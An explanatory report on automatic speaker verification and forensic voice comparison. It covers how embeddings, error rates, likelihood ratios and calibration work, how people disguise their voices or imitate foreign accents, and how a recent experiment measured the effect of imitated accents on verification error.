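# Imitated foreign accents and disguised voices: how well automatic speaker verification copes, and what that means for forensic voice comparison

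## How does a machine decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker?

Automatic speaker verification software compares two voice recordings and produces a score used to decide whether they come from the same speaker. Telephone services use it to check a caller's voice against one the customer enrolled earlier. Forensic laboratories use closely related software to compare a recording of an unknown voice, such as a threatening call, with a recording of a suspect.

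The comparison is difficult because the same person can sound different from one recording to the next. *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020) lists several causes: casual or formal speech, mood, tiredness, the time between recordings, background noise, echo, the telephone line and the file format. Such a difference between two recordings is called a mismatch, and a speaker who fakes a foreign accent or disguises their voice adds one on purpose. The software has to discount the mismatch and keep what is characteristic of the speaker.

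Several tasks in this field have similar names but require different answers. In verification, the software accepts or rejects the claim that two recordings contain the same speaker. In identification, it picks the best match for a recording from a list of speakers it already holds. In forensic voice comparison, the examiner reports how strongly the recordings support one account over another and leaves the court to decide who spoke. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a critique of the idea that every voice is a unique imprint, sets out the usual two accounts: both recordings come from the same speaker, or the questioned one comes from somebody else in a relevant population, meaning the group of speakers from which the voice could have come if it is not the suspect's. Many authors call this work "forensic speaker identification", although the examiner doesn't identify the speaker. Some also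 shorten automatic speaker recognition to "ASR", which elsewhere usually stands for speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text.

### From sound to score

Suppose the questioned recording is 46 seconds of a call to a call centre and the known-speaker recording is two minutes of a police interview. Sigona and Grimaldi (2023) tested software on recordings of about these lengths in *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*. An examiner or a detection program first removes silence, stray noises and other people's voices.

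What remains goes through a standard measurement, which Morrison and colleagues describe step by step. The software takes a slice of sound about 20 milliseconds long and works out how much energy it contains at each frequency. It adds up that energy in some 26 overlapping bands, spaced on the mel scale, which follows human hearing rather than hertz. It takes the logarithm of each band, fits a series of cosine curves to the resulting outline and keeps the first 14 or so coefficients. Those few numbers describe the smoothed shape of the spectrum and leave out its fine ripple. Engineers call them mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. The window then moves on by 10 milliseconds and the software repeats the procedure, so every second of speech yields 100 short lists and the 46-second call yields about 4,600. (There is no principled reason to imitate human hearing when the aim is to tell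 speakers apart. MFCCs simply work well.)

A telephone line alters the sound in a constant way. Subtracting each coefficient's average over the recording removes that effect, but it also removes the speaker's own average, so some information about the speaker is lost even at this stage. The subtraction usually improves performance when the two recordings came over different channels, but tends to worsen it when they came over the same one.

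A neural network then turns the 4,600 lists into one. In the system described in *X-VECTORS* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018), the first layers process 15 slices at a time. A pooling layer computes the mean and standard deviation of their output over the whole recording, and a further layer reduces these statistics to 512 numbers. This list, called the speaker embedding, is the same length however long the recording is.

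The network learns to do this because it is trained to identify the speaker of each short clip from a list of several thousand, while an algorithm adjusts its connections to reduce the mistakes. Engineers then remove the layer that identifies speakers, because those particular speakers are of no interest, and keep an earlier layer that describes voices in general. Snyder and colleagues also trained the network on copies of the clips with added babble, music, noise or echo, to make the embeddings less sensitive to all four.

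With two embeddings in hand, the simplest score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures only similarity, which is a limitation, since two recordings can be similar just because both voices are ordinary.

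Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA) takes this into account. It compares how probable the two embeddings are if one speaker produced both with how probable they are if two speakers did, given how much people differ from each other and how much each person varies. Morrison and colleagues illustrate it with voices that consist of a single number, where the population average is 0, the variance between speakers is 1 and the variance within a speaker is 0.25. Recordings at −1.5 and −1 are then 2.4 times as probable if they come from one speaker as if they come from two. Recordings at −0.25 and +0.25 are just as close together, but the ratio is only about 1.4 because many other people have voices near the population average. For recordings at −1.5 and +1, the ratio is about 0.01.

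Morrison and colleagues also warn that if a score ignores how typical the voices are, no later processing can restore that information. Many recent systems nonetheless use the cosine. Engineers often reduce the problem by also comparing each recording with a cohort of other speakers and rescaling the score accordingly. A high score against one person then counts for less if the recording scores high against the cohort too.

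### Thresholds and the equal error rate

A verification system in use accepts any pair of recordings that scores above a set threshold and rejects the rest. It can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection treats two recordings of the same speaker as coming from different people, and a false acceptance treats recordings of two different speakers as coming from one person. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022), the rules of a contest in voice anonymisation, defines the false acceptance rate as the share of different-speaker pairs that score above the threshold, and the false rejection rate as the share of same-speaker pairs that score at or below it.

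Take an invented test with ten pairs of each kind.

- Same-speaker scores: 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.31
- Different-speaker scores: 0.55, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.20, 0.15, 0.11, 0.04

At a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts no impostors but rejects four of the ten genuine speakers. At 0.30, it rejects no genuine speakers but accepts four of the ten impostors. At 0.45, it makes one error of each kind, so both error rates are 10%. This shared rate is called the equal error rate (EER), and it is the figure researchers quote most often.

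The EER is convenient because it summarises a system's accuracy in one number without anyone having to decide which type of error is worse. But researchers find the threshold separately for each test, after the test is over and using the correct answers. A bank has to set its threshold before a customer calls and apply it however the caller's voice sounds.

The difference matters a great deal when something shifts the scores. Suppose a mismatch lowers every same-speaker score in the example by 0.20 and leaves the impostors' scores unchanged. The EER rises from 10% to 30%, at a new threshold of 0.35, and half of the genuine speakers now fail at the old threshold of 0.45. If the mismatch instead lowers all twenty scores by 0.20, the EER stays at 10%, but half of the genuine speakers still fail at the old threshold.

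| Invented test | EER, and the threshold that gives it | False rejections at 0.45 | False acceptances at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10%, at 0.45 | 10% | 10% |
| Same-speaker scores fall by 0.20 | 30%, at 0.35 | 50% | 10% |
| All scores fall by 0.20 | 10%, at 0.25 | 50% | 0% |

Based on the EER in the last row, a researcher would report that the mismatch had done no harm, even though half of the bank's customers could not reach their accounts. An EER shows how well scores separate speakers within a test. The error rates at a threshold set beforehand show what happens to a system already in use.

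### Likelihood ratios and calibration

A threshold is unsuitable for court because it reduces a narrow pass and an overwhelming match to the same "yes", and because it requires the examiner to decide how much doubt the court should tolerate. The likelihood ratio avoids both problems. It expresses how many times more probable the evidence is if the recordings come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers. A value of 100 supports the same-speaker account, 0.01 supports the different-speaker account just as strongly, and 1 supports neither.

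The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, based on the other evidence, that the suspect was the speaker. It is not itself the probability that the suspect spoke. If those odds were 1 to 100, a likelihood ratio of 7.4 would raise them to about 1 to 14, so it would still be far more likely that somebody else made the call.

A raw cosine score of 0.52 ranks above one of 0.47, but neither number shows how strongly the recordings support a shared speaker. PLDA produces scores in the form of a likelihood ratio, but examiners can't take these at face value either, because its assumptions about voices hold only roughly. Examiners therefore calibrate the scores to obtain usable likelihood ratios. They run the system on many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known, then use the results to estimate how much more common the score in the case is among same-speaker pairs than among different-speaker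 pairs.

Morrison and colleagues give a small example with two bell curves of equal width. Same-speaker scores centre on +0.5, different-speaker scores centre on −1.5, and both have a variance of 1. At a score of +0.5 the same-speaker curve has a height of 0.399 and the different-speaker curve a height of 0.054, so the likelihood ratio is 0.399/0.054, or 7.39. In logarithms the whole conversion shrinks to a straight line:

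$$\ln(\text{LR}) = 1 + 2 \times \text{score}$$

A score of −0.5 therefore gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Examiners usually fit the line by logistic regression, which works better when the curves are not quite bell-shaped. The line has only two parameters, so a modest set of recordings can be enough to estimate them.

The pairs of recordings used to calibrate and test the system should come from the relevant population and reproduce the conditions of the case, with one recording like the questioned one and the other like the known one. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) describes how forensic laboratories divide this material, using one part to calibrate the system and another to check how well it performs. Choosing the material is the most important judgement left to the human expert. If the expert overlooks a relevant condition, the software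 still produces a likelihood ratio, but one based on conditions that differ from those of the case, so it may overstate or understate the strength of the evidence.

Calibration also lets users who need a threshold calculate it directly from the costs of the errors and the expected share of impostors, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) explains. If genuine callers and impostors are equally common and a false acceptance costs a bank ten times as much as a false rejection, the bank should accept a caller when the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. This works only while the calibration fits the incoming voices.

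### Measuring the quality of likelihood ratios

Error rates make a poor yardstick for likelihood ratios. They treat a wrong answer of 1.1 and a wrong answer of 10,000 alike, although only the second could help to convict somebody. Forensic researchers therefore use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, written Cllr:

$$C_{\text{llr}}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\text{LR}_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\!\left(1+\text{LR}_j\right)\right]$$

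Here N<sub>s</sub> is the number of same-speaker pairs and N<sub>d</sub> is the number of different-speaker pairs. The formula gives each pair a penalty, averages the penalties within each group, and then averages the two results. A same-speaker pair with a likelihood ratio of 100 gets a penalty of 0.014. The penalty rises to 1.6 for a ratio of 1/2, which is mildly misleading, and to 6.7 for a ratio of 1/100.

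A perfect system scores 0. A useless system that gives every comparison a likelihood ratio of 1 scores 1. Every penalty in both sums is then log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1) = 1, so each group averages 1 and half of their total is 1. Any system that scores above 1 is worse than the useless one, and a court would do better to ignore it.

Bad results can have two separate causes, and Cllr splits accordingly:

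$$C_{\text{llr}}=C_{\text{llr}}^{\min}+C_{\text{llr}}^{\text{cal}}$$

Cllr-min is the discrimination loss, the part of Cllr that remains because same-speaker and different-speaker scores overlap. Cllr-cal is the calibration loss, the part added by attaching the wrong strength to those scores. As van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) explain in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, researchers separate the two by recalibrating the results with pool adjacent violators, an algorithm that uses the correct answers to find the best-fitting likelihood ratios while keeping the scores in order. The Cllr after recalibration is Cllr-min, and subtracting it from the original Cllr gives Cllr-cal.

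An invented system illustrates the split. It classifies 90% of same-speaker pairs and 90% of different-speaker pairs correctly, and it has only two outputs, one number for "same" and its reciprocal for "different". The correct number for "same" is 9, because the system gives that output nine times as often for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs. Cllr is then 0.47, all of it discrimination loss. If the system outputs 100 instead, Cllr rises to 0.68. If it outputs 1,000, Cllr reaches 0.998, almost the same as for a system that provides no information, even though it still classifies 90% of pairs correctly. Discrimination loss is still 0.47, and the other 0.53 comes from overstating the strength of the evidence.

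Calibration can correct that sort of error. In one system described by Morrison and colleagues, it lowered the Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698. But Cllr-min has the same weakness as the EER, because both assume that someone tuned the system using the test's correct answers. A laboratory faced with an unfamiliar kind of voice can't do that, so the full Cllr is the relevant measure of its performance.

A good value is hard to define. Among the speaker-recognition tests that van Lierop and colleagues judged closest to casework, the best published values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98, and much of that spread may reflect the recordings rather than the software. The measure also gives equal weight to evidence that wrongly points at a suspect and evidence that wrongly points away, which not everyone will accept in a criminal trial.

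### Four generations of system

Before neural networks, the standard method from about 2000 was GMM-UBM, a Gaussian mixture model with a universal background model. It pools the MFCCs of many speakers and models how they are spread as a sum of bell-shaped distributions (Gaussians), commonly 1,024. To model the known speaker, the software shifts the centres of these Gaussians towards that speaker's MFCCs. It then calculates how much better the shifted Gaussians fit each slice of the questioned recording than the original ones do, and averages the results.

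The i-vector became the dominant method around 2010. The software joins the centres of all the clouds into one list. With 42 measurements per slice (14 coefficients, their rates of change, and the rates of change of those), the list has 43,008 numbers, which the software compresses to around 400. The compression keeps whatever varies most between recordings, including differences between rooms and telephone lines as well as speakers, so a further stage has to pick out the directions that separate speakers.

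The x-vector, the neural embedding that Snyder and colleagues describe, got much of its advantage over the i-vector from training data. On Speakers in the Wild, a collection of English-language video recordings, its equal error rate (EER) was at first slightly higher than that of a plain i-vector system, at 9.40% against 9.29%. Once both systems were also trained on noisy copies of the training recordings and a large set of celebrity videos, the EER fell to 4.16% for the x-vector and 7.45% for the i-vector.

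Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020) introduced ECAPA-TDNN, a refinement of the x-vector network. Its main novelty is that, when pooling, it learns which slices matter for which property of the voice instead of giving every slice equal weight. It can therefore draw some information from vowels and some from consonants. They trained it on 5,994 speakers, and it produces embeddings of 192 numbers. Its EER was 0.87% on VoxCeleb1, a standard test made from celebrity videos.

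That figure is unrealistic for a criminal case. All four generations have also been tested on the same forensically realistic material, mobile-telephone recordings of spontaneous conversation by 98 British men of widely varying ages and regional and social backgrounds. Hughes, Xu and colleagues had earlier used these recordings in *Exploring individual speaker behaviour within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system* (2024). The test set contained three to seven recordings from each of 48 men, and the calibration set contained two from each of the other 50. The software was VOCALISE 2021, a forensic program that offers all four methods. The table compares the results with those that Sigona and Grimaldi list for a different forensic test of 61 speakers, which paired simulated police interviews with landline calls. Every EER in the table uses a threshold fitted to the test.

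| Generation | EER, 48 British men | Cllr | Cllr-min | Cllr-cal | EER, 61-speaker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM-UBM | 44.5% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 12.6% to 13.9% |
| i-vector | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 4.7% to 9.6% |
| x-vector | 3.0% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.2% to 5.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 7.0% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 2.0% to 5.3% |

On the British calls, GMM-UBM did little better than chance (50%), but on the other test it got about seven out of eight pairs right. An EER depends on both the system and the recordings, so it means very little unless both are specified.

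The newest method, ECAPA-TDNN, also did worse than its predecessor, x-vectors, on the British calls. The scoring may plausibly explain this, because VOCALISE compared the ECAPA-TDNN embeddings by plain cosine but used PLDA for the x-vectors. In the 61-speaker test, Sigona and Grimaldi got an EER of 5.3% from ECAPA-TDNN with a plain cosine. When they first normalised each embedding against the 100 training recordings most like it, the EER fell to 2.0% and Cllr fell from 0.258 to 0.089. However, the two tests differ in too many ways to establish that scoring caused the weaker result on the British calls. The normalised version was their best, but its likelihood ratios varied more than those of any other system in the comparison when they compared a questioned recording with several recordings of the same person. The 95% interval was about 2.5 powers of ten either way, so the choice of recording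 could change the reported strength of the evidence several hundredfold.

*CoLMbo-SV* (2026), a recent attempt to make speaker verification explain its scores, also points out that averages hide this kind of thing. On the British calls, the x-vector system separated same-speaker from different-speaker pairs perfectly for 38 of the 48 men. All of the overlap came from the other ten. Two of them had high likelihood ratios in several comparisons with one particular other man, and a first examination suggested that the voices really were alike, for instance in voice quality. The remaining eight each had a single "problem" recording. Any same-speaker comparison that included it gave weak support or wrongly favoured different speakers, while comparisons among the man's other recordings gave strong, correct support. When phoneticians listened to the problem recordings and measured them, they found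 differences from the same men's other calls. Some differences were technical, and others were in how the man was speaking that day, such as greater vocal effort or more variable pitch.

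## How do people change their voices, and how often does it happen in criminal cases?

A caller can unintentionally speak with more effort or vary their pitch more than usual. People also change their voices on purpose, and their goal largely determines which error the software is likely to make.

Voice disguise is a deliberate change of voice to hide who is speaking, while impersonation is an attempt to sound like a particular person. *A Study of Intentional Voice Modifications for Evading Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Kajarekar, Bratt and colleagues, 2006) links each aim to a type of recognition error. A blackmailer who disguises his voice benefits from a false rejection, and an impersonator who phones somebody else's bank needs a false acceptance.

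An imitated accent is one that the speaker puts on, unlike the genuine accent of somebody speaking a second language. It usually serves as a disguise. It can also lead investigators to look for suspects in the wrong group of people, as Torstensson, Eriksson and Sullivan note in *Mimicked accents*, a paper from a 2004 speech conference in Sydney. Because the speaker copies a group and not a particular person, the most likely error is again a false rejection.

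Amateurs are much better at changing their own voice than at matching somebody else's. In *Voice disguise vs. Impersonation*, Delvaux, Caucheteux and colleagues asked 22 French speakers to read a text in their ordinary voices, in two disguises of their own and in imitation of two other participants. They averaged the energy at each frequency over a whole reading and calculated an index of how much these average spectra differed. A person's altered voices differed from their ordinary voice by 3.4, compared with about 2.3 between repeated readings in one voice and about 4.4 between the ordinary voices of two different people. Imitation did not bring the speakers closer to their targets on average. The average difference from one target was 4.33 before the imitation and 4.47 during it, and the difference from the other went from 5.21 to 5.37. These results suggest that a poor impersonator may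 fail to pass for the target and still become harder to recognise, although an average spectrum is a much cruder description of a voice than a speaker embedding.

### The means available

Rodman's *Speaker Recognition of Disguised Voices* defines disguise as any departure from the normal voice, whatever the cause, so hoarseness, drunkenness and a bad telephone line all count. It separates deliberate changes from accidental ones, and electronic changes from non-electronic ones. Most people use "disguise" to mean deliberate changes made without electronics, which Rodman sorts by whether they affect the vocal folds, the speech sounds, the timing and melody, or the physical shape of the vocal tract. The table uses slightly finer categories and adds software.

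| Means | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pitch | Speaking higher or lower than usual |
| Phonation (how the vocal folds vibrate) | Whisper, creaky voice, falsetto, breathy or pressed voice |
| Articulation | Talking through the nose, feigning a lisp, holding the larynx low |
| Objects and obstructions | Pen between the teeth, pinched nostrils, handkerchief over the mouth |
| Rate and melody | Slow speech, monotone, unusual pauses |
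| Accent | Foreign accent, regional dialect |
| Software | Electronic scrambling, voice conversion, voice cloning |

Pitch is the listener's impression of the fundamental frequency (f0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Speakers can change it easily and still be understood. A speaker who raises or lowers it far enough also moves the larynx. Růžičková and Skarnitzl (2017) explain in *Voice Disguise Strategies in Czech Male Speakers* that a raised larynx shortens the vocal tract and so raises the formants, the resonances that depend on the tract's length and shape.

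Falsetto and creaky voice change the pitch too, but by changing how the vocal folds vibrate. In falsetto, the speaker stretches the folds tight and only their front part vibrates, very fast. In creaky voice, again only the front part vibrates, but slowly and weakly. In a whisper, the folds do not vibrate at all, so there is no f0 to measure.

Articulatory disguises alter the vocal tract above the vocal folds, not the folds themselves. Phoneticians use the term supralaryngeal setting for a posture of the tongue, lips, jaw or larynx that the speaker holds throughout. One Czech man changed only the height of his larynx, and Růžičková and Skarnitzl judged the result both natural and very effective. An object in the mouth also forces a setting. A pen between the front teeth, for instance, fixes the jaw, spreads the lips and pushes the tongue back, and its effect on each sound depends on how the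 speaker normally makes that sound.

The categories overlap. An accent involves articulation, melody and rhythm together, and an impersonator may use every means in the table at once.

### What speakers choose when left to themselves

In *A report on a voice disguise experiment*, Masthoff (1996) recorded 20 speakers in their ordinary voices and then in disguise. The speakers were told to imagine they were blackmailers leaving a telephone message, according to Sobol (2015), whose thesis *Sociophonetic Deception* used a similar design. Most of Masthoff's speakers changed their phonation, and none changed more than two aspects of their speech.

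The experiment had only 20 speakers, so the percentages that Sobol and Rodman quote from it represent small numbers of people. Seven speakers changed only their phonation, four changed only their articulation, and nine combined two changes. Only three successfully masked their ordinary voices, and many speakers with strong regional accents did not try to hide their accents. Masthoff concluded that a disguise leaves large parts of a person's vocal behaviour intact for an examiner to study.

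Masthoff's finding that men and women changed their pitch in opposite directions needs more caution than it usually gets. Sobol reports in *The Element of Vocal Disguise in Sociophonetic Deception* that 31% of Masthoff's speakers, all men, raised their pitch and 23%, all women, lowered it. Neither percentage gives a whole number of people out of 20, but both fit the 13 speakers who changed their phonation. If they were calculated from those 13, the contrast rests on four men and three women. Sobol's own experiment in Newfoundland did not reproduce it. Five women and four men raised their pitch, and two of each sex lowered it.

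*Effects of voice disguise on speaking fundamental frequency* (Künzel, 2000) reports a different pattern from a larger experiment. In it, 100 people read a text on five occasions over six months, first normally and then in two disguises chosen from higher pitch, lower pitch and a pinched nose. People with higher than average voices tended to raise their pitch, sometimes into falsetto, while those with lower than average voices tended to lower it, often until they creaked throughout. The tendency to go lower was much clearer in men, and women were generally more reluctant to make drastic changes. Künzel had seen the same relation in casework, so the direction of a disguise is a modest clue to the speaker's normal voice. For example, a man who disguises his voice on the telephone by lowering it probably doesn't have a high voice. The speakers also articulated more slowly and paused more often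 and for longer when they changed their pitch, probably because keeping up the disguise took concentration.

Růžičková and Skarnitzl asked 100 Czech men, with an average age of 26, to imagine reporting to a criminal boss over a telephone that the police might be tapping. The men had time to think of a disguise and were not given a list to choose from. Seventy changed their pitch, 41 upwards and 29 downwards. Forty-two changed their phonation: 13 spoke breathily, 13 used a pressed voice, five creaked, four whispered, three went into falsetto, and a few did something more unusual, such as speaking while breathing in. Thirty-nine altered the resonance of their voices, most often by talking through the nose, and 25 altered their melody or pausing. Only 11 men slowed down and three sped up, and nobody relied on speech rate alone. Three men put on a foreign accent, none tried a dialect, and three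 made no audible change.

Thirty-one of the men made only one change to their voices, compared with just over half of Masthoff's speakers. Some combined several changes, including one man who raised his pitch, stretched the ends of his phrases and feigned several speech defects. The two experiments used different categories of change, so their counts of speakers who made one or two changes are not exactly comparable.

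The popular methods were not especially effective. Růžičková compared each man's two recordings by ear and rated 53 of the disguises easy to see through, 32 moderately hard and 15 difficult. Eight of the difficult ones also sounded natural. Seven of those eight men had changed their articulation and six their pitch, but only two had changed their phonation. These ratings are the opinion of one listener who knew that both recordings came from the same man, and eight speakers are too few to rank the methods.

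Accents were much more common in the American experiment by Kajarekar and colleagues. Among their 32 speakers, 18 changed their pitch in at least one recording, 11 tried a Southern accent, and ten tried a French, Russian, German, Indian or Israeli one. The set-up probably explains much of the difference from the Czech results. The experimenters suggested accents as an example, did not let speakers cover their mouths, and asked each person for at least two different disguises, so someone who had already used a high voice had to try something else. The Czech result, three men out of 100, is a better guide to how often people choose a foreign accent first, at least among young Czech men reading aloud.

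### How often disguise occurs in casework

Almost all the available figures on how often people disguise their voices in criminal cases come from Germany, and the newest is 20 years old. They range from under 5% to 69%, mainly because they cover different kinds of case.

| Cases counted | Date of the figure | Share with disguise |
|---|---|---|
| All cases investigated at Trier University | 1988–1995 | Under 5% |
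| German cases in which the offender spoke and may have expected a recording | 1989–1994 | 52% |
| Blackmail cases within that group | 1989–1994 | 69% |
| Speaker identification cases at the German Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) | Published 2000 | 15–25% |
| 175 forensic cases examined by Braun | Published 2006 | 22.9% |

The Trier figure and the two high ones all come from Masthoff. Růžičková and Skarnitzl quote the first, and Rodman quotes the 52% and the 69%. The three figures are compatible if most of the Trier recordings were of people who did not know that anyone was listening, since they would have no reason to disguise their voices, unlike a blackmailer who phones the victim's home. Künzel reported the BKA range, which Skoog Waller and Eriksson (2016) repeat in *Vocal Age Disguise*. It covers ordinary vocal disguises such as whisper, falsetto and imitated accents, but not those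 that rely on a device. Braun's percentage amounts to 40 cases out of 175, most often harassment and extortion, and 65% of the disguises involved phonation.

In all these crimes, the offender has to speak to somebody and can foresee a recording. Künzel also found disguise more often in abductions, sexual harassment and hoax calls. Rodman cites a similar observation from Brazil, where disguise was typical of kidnappers, but found no figures for the United States because the states and the federal government kept separate records. Voices are also evidence in other crimes. Künzel (1994), in *On the problem of speaker identification by victims and witnesses*, counted 59 homicides among 538 German cases handled in 18 months. That figure does not show how many of the speakers disguised their voices.

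These percentages may be too low even for their own time, because examiners can count only the disguises they notice. An examiner may mistake a natural-sounding disguise for the speaker's ordinary voice and record the case as undisguised.

These figures may also be out of date. The recordings that reach the BKA have shifted from telephone calls towards voice messages, videos and room surveillance, according to Klug, Jessen and colleagues. Someone recorded by a hidden microphone has less reason to disguise their voice than someone making a ransom call, so the shift could have reduced the share of disguised voices, though software could have increased it. Electronic disguise accounted for less than 1% of all cases in Masthoff's figures, but Růžičková and Skarnitzl thought in 2017 that it was becoming more common. Voice cloning now also lets a caller impersonate a particular person. Notebookcheck,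 a technology news site, estimates that a clone needs roughly ten to sixty seconds of that person's clean speech to stay convincing throughout a telephone call.

Künzel included foreign accents among the most frequent disguises, alongside falsetto, whisper, creaky voice and a pinched nose. But none of the figures gives a separate share for accents, so how often an examiner should expect one is unknown.

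### What a faked foreign accent consists of

In a genuine foreign accent, the sounds and rhythms of the speaker's first language carry over into the second. Someone faking the accent relies instead on their idea of how foreigners talk.

Torstensson and colleagues studied that idea in three Swedish men, all advanced learners of English. Without warning, they asked each man to read a newspaper article aloud in Swedish as if trying to convince a listener that he was English. The men then read it in their normal voices. They took home a recording of an Englishman reading the same article in Swedish, listened to it for a week and tried the imitation again.

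The table shows how the third man's faked accent would have changed the article's sentence *Andra djur sjunker ännu djupare ner i vintervila* ("Other animals sink even deeper into hibernation"). Torstensson and colleagues transcribe his *djur* and *djupare*, and the other entries are based on the changes they describe in his reading as a whole.

| Word | Ordinary Swedish | Faked English accent |
|---|---|---|
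| *Andra* (other) | Rolled *r* | English *r*, and *a* further forward in the mouth |
| *djur* (animals) | Silent *d*, so it begins like "you" | Begins like "jury", and ends in an English *r* |
| *sjunker* (sink) | Rolled *r* | English *r* |
| *djupare* (deeper) | Silent *d*, rolled *r* | Begins like "jury", English *r* |
| *ner* (down) | Steady long *e* | The *e* glides, roughly as in "day", before an English *r* |
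| *vintervila* (hibernation) | Rolled *r* | English *r*, and *a* further forward |

The man kept much of the Swedish pronunciation. The long vowels in *djur*, *ner* and *vila* stayed long, and the short ones stayed short. He also kept the Swedish pattern of giving some words one pitch peak and others two. His overall melody did change, with stress on the wrong syllables and much larger swings in pitch.

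All three men changed how they pronounced *r* and *a*, turned long vowels into diphthongs and used English pronunciations of words such as *procent*. But one also spoke considerably more slowly and used an *r* from the back of the throat, which is a feature of speech in southern Sweden, not England.

The real Englishman, who had lived in Sweden for ten years, neither pronounced the *d* in *djur* nor replaced Swedish words with English ones. He did turn some *s* sounds into *z*, which none of the Swedes copied even after a week with his recording. Swedish has no *z*, so they may not have noticed it. Their imitations did improve over the week, as all three began to weaken unstressed vowels like he did and kept all the features they had already used. This pilot study had only three imitators and one genuine speaker, so it can suggest what to look for in a fake accent but cannot provide a test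 for one.

Germans who feign a French accent make a similar mistake. French has no *h* sound. In *Variation of glottal activity in French accent imitation produced by native Germans*, Neuhauser (2011) found that imitators often replaced the *h* with a catch in the throat. That catch is a German habit, commonly used before words that begin with a vowel, and the imitators rarely managed to change this habit consistently. The real French speakers often pronounced the German *h* correctly.

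People rely on stereotypes in other imitations too. When Skoog Waller and Eriksson asked Swedish adults to sound 20 years older, the men lowered their pitch, although men's pitch tends to rise from middle age.

Speakers also find it difficult to keep up a disguise. *Voice Disguise Using a Foreign Accent* (Neuhauser, 2008) examined how long Germans could maintain a French accent. Most of the changes were in articulation, half of the speakers also varied their pitch, and wording and grammar changed less. Some of the features matched those expected of real French speakers, but the imitators generally could not produce them consistently. A longer recording gives an examiner a better chance of finding a stretch in which the speaker's own pronunciation returns.

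Some people can imitate a foreign accent well. One of the three Czech men who chose this disguise combined an apparently Russian accent with a strongly breathy voice. He raised his vowels, shifted a few consonants slightly, and changed his stress and rhythm throughout. Růžičková and Skarnitzl found the result consistent, natural and difficult to match to his ordinary voice. However, he and the three Swedes were reading from a text. A caller negotiating a ransom also has to decide what to say, which leaves less attention for the accent.

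## What happens to error rates when a speaker imitates a foreign accent?

In the fullest direct test so far, a modern speaker verification system's equal error rate (EER) rose from 5.17% to 6.50% for women and from 3.33% to 3.60% for men when speakers imitated a foreign accent (Hopponen, Kinnunen et al., 2025, *FROST-EMA*). These increases are small and may be due to chance, because the experiment had so few speakers.

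### The FROST-EMA experiment

The speakers were 18 Finnish–Russian bilinguals, eight women and ten men, aged 21 to 49. Eleven were native speakers of Finnish and seven of Russian. Their command of the second language ranged from beginner to excellent.

Each speaker did the same tasks in three ways. Finns spoke ordinary Finnish, then Finnish with an imitated Russian accent, then Russian. Native Russian speakers spoke ordinary Russian, then Russian with an imitated Finnish accent, then Finnish.

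Hopponen and colleagues made the recordings mainly to study how people move their tongues and lips. They used electromagnetic articulography (EMA), which tracks small sensors glued in and around the mouth. Each speaker had three on the tongue and four on the lips.

The speaker verification test enrolled each person with a reading of the fable *The North Wind and the Sun* in their ordinary native speech. The test recordings were single sentences meaning "Say ___ again", with a different word in the gap each time. This resembles a case in which the police have a suspect's normal voice and a questioned recording with a fake accent, though here the questioned recording is only one short sentence. The system was a ready-made ECAPA-TDNN network from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit.

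The three conditions together had 3,933 same-speaker trials and 31,911 different-speaker trials. These totals exactly match a design in which every test sentence is compared with the enrolment of every speaker of the same sex, giving seven impostor comparisons for each woman's sentence and nine for each man's.

| Test speech | Women: EER | Women: same-speaker errors | Men: EER | Men: same-speaker errors |
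|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 5.17% | about 30 | 3.33% | about 24 |
| Native language, imitated accent | 6.50% | about 38 | 3.60% | about 26 |
| Second language | 3.33% | about 19 | 4.27% | about 31 |

The error counts are estimates based on the assumption that the same-speaker trials were divided evenly among the three conditions, with about 580 trials per condition for the women and 730 for the men.

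### How much weight the figures can bear

When speakers imitated the accent, there were about eight more errors among the women's sentences and two more among the men's. Even if each sentence had come from a different woman, a difference as large as the women's would arise by chance about one time in three. In fact, the sentences came from only eight women, each contributing about 73 per condition, so one good imitator could account for all eight extra errors. Hopponen and colleagues do not report confidence intervals or results for individual speakers, so it is unclear whether the accent affected everyone slightly or one person a lot.

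The second-language results also show that an EER can easily change for reasons other than a fake accent. The women's EER fell by 1.84 percentage points when they switched language, a larger change than the 1.33-point rise with the fake accent. The men's EER rose when they switched. Hopponen and colleagues suggest that the system may respond differently to men and women, but the choice of impostors is a simpler explanation.

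In *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, Reuter and Jessen (2025) found with the same SpeechBrain network that two different people tend to get a higher score when they speak the same language. Six of the eight women in FROST-EMA were Finns. Most of the women they were compared with had enrolled in Finnish, so the languages usually matched when they spoke Finnish and differed when they spoke Russian. The share of the women's impostor comparisons in which both people spoke the same language therefore fell from 57% to 43%. Among the men, who were evenly divided between the two native languages, it rose from 44% to 56%. This should have made impostors easier to reject for the women and harder for the men, which fits the direction of both results. The imitated-accent test does not have this problem, because everyone was speaking their native language.

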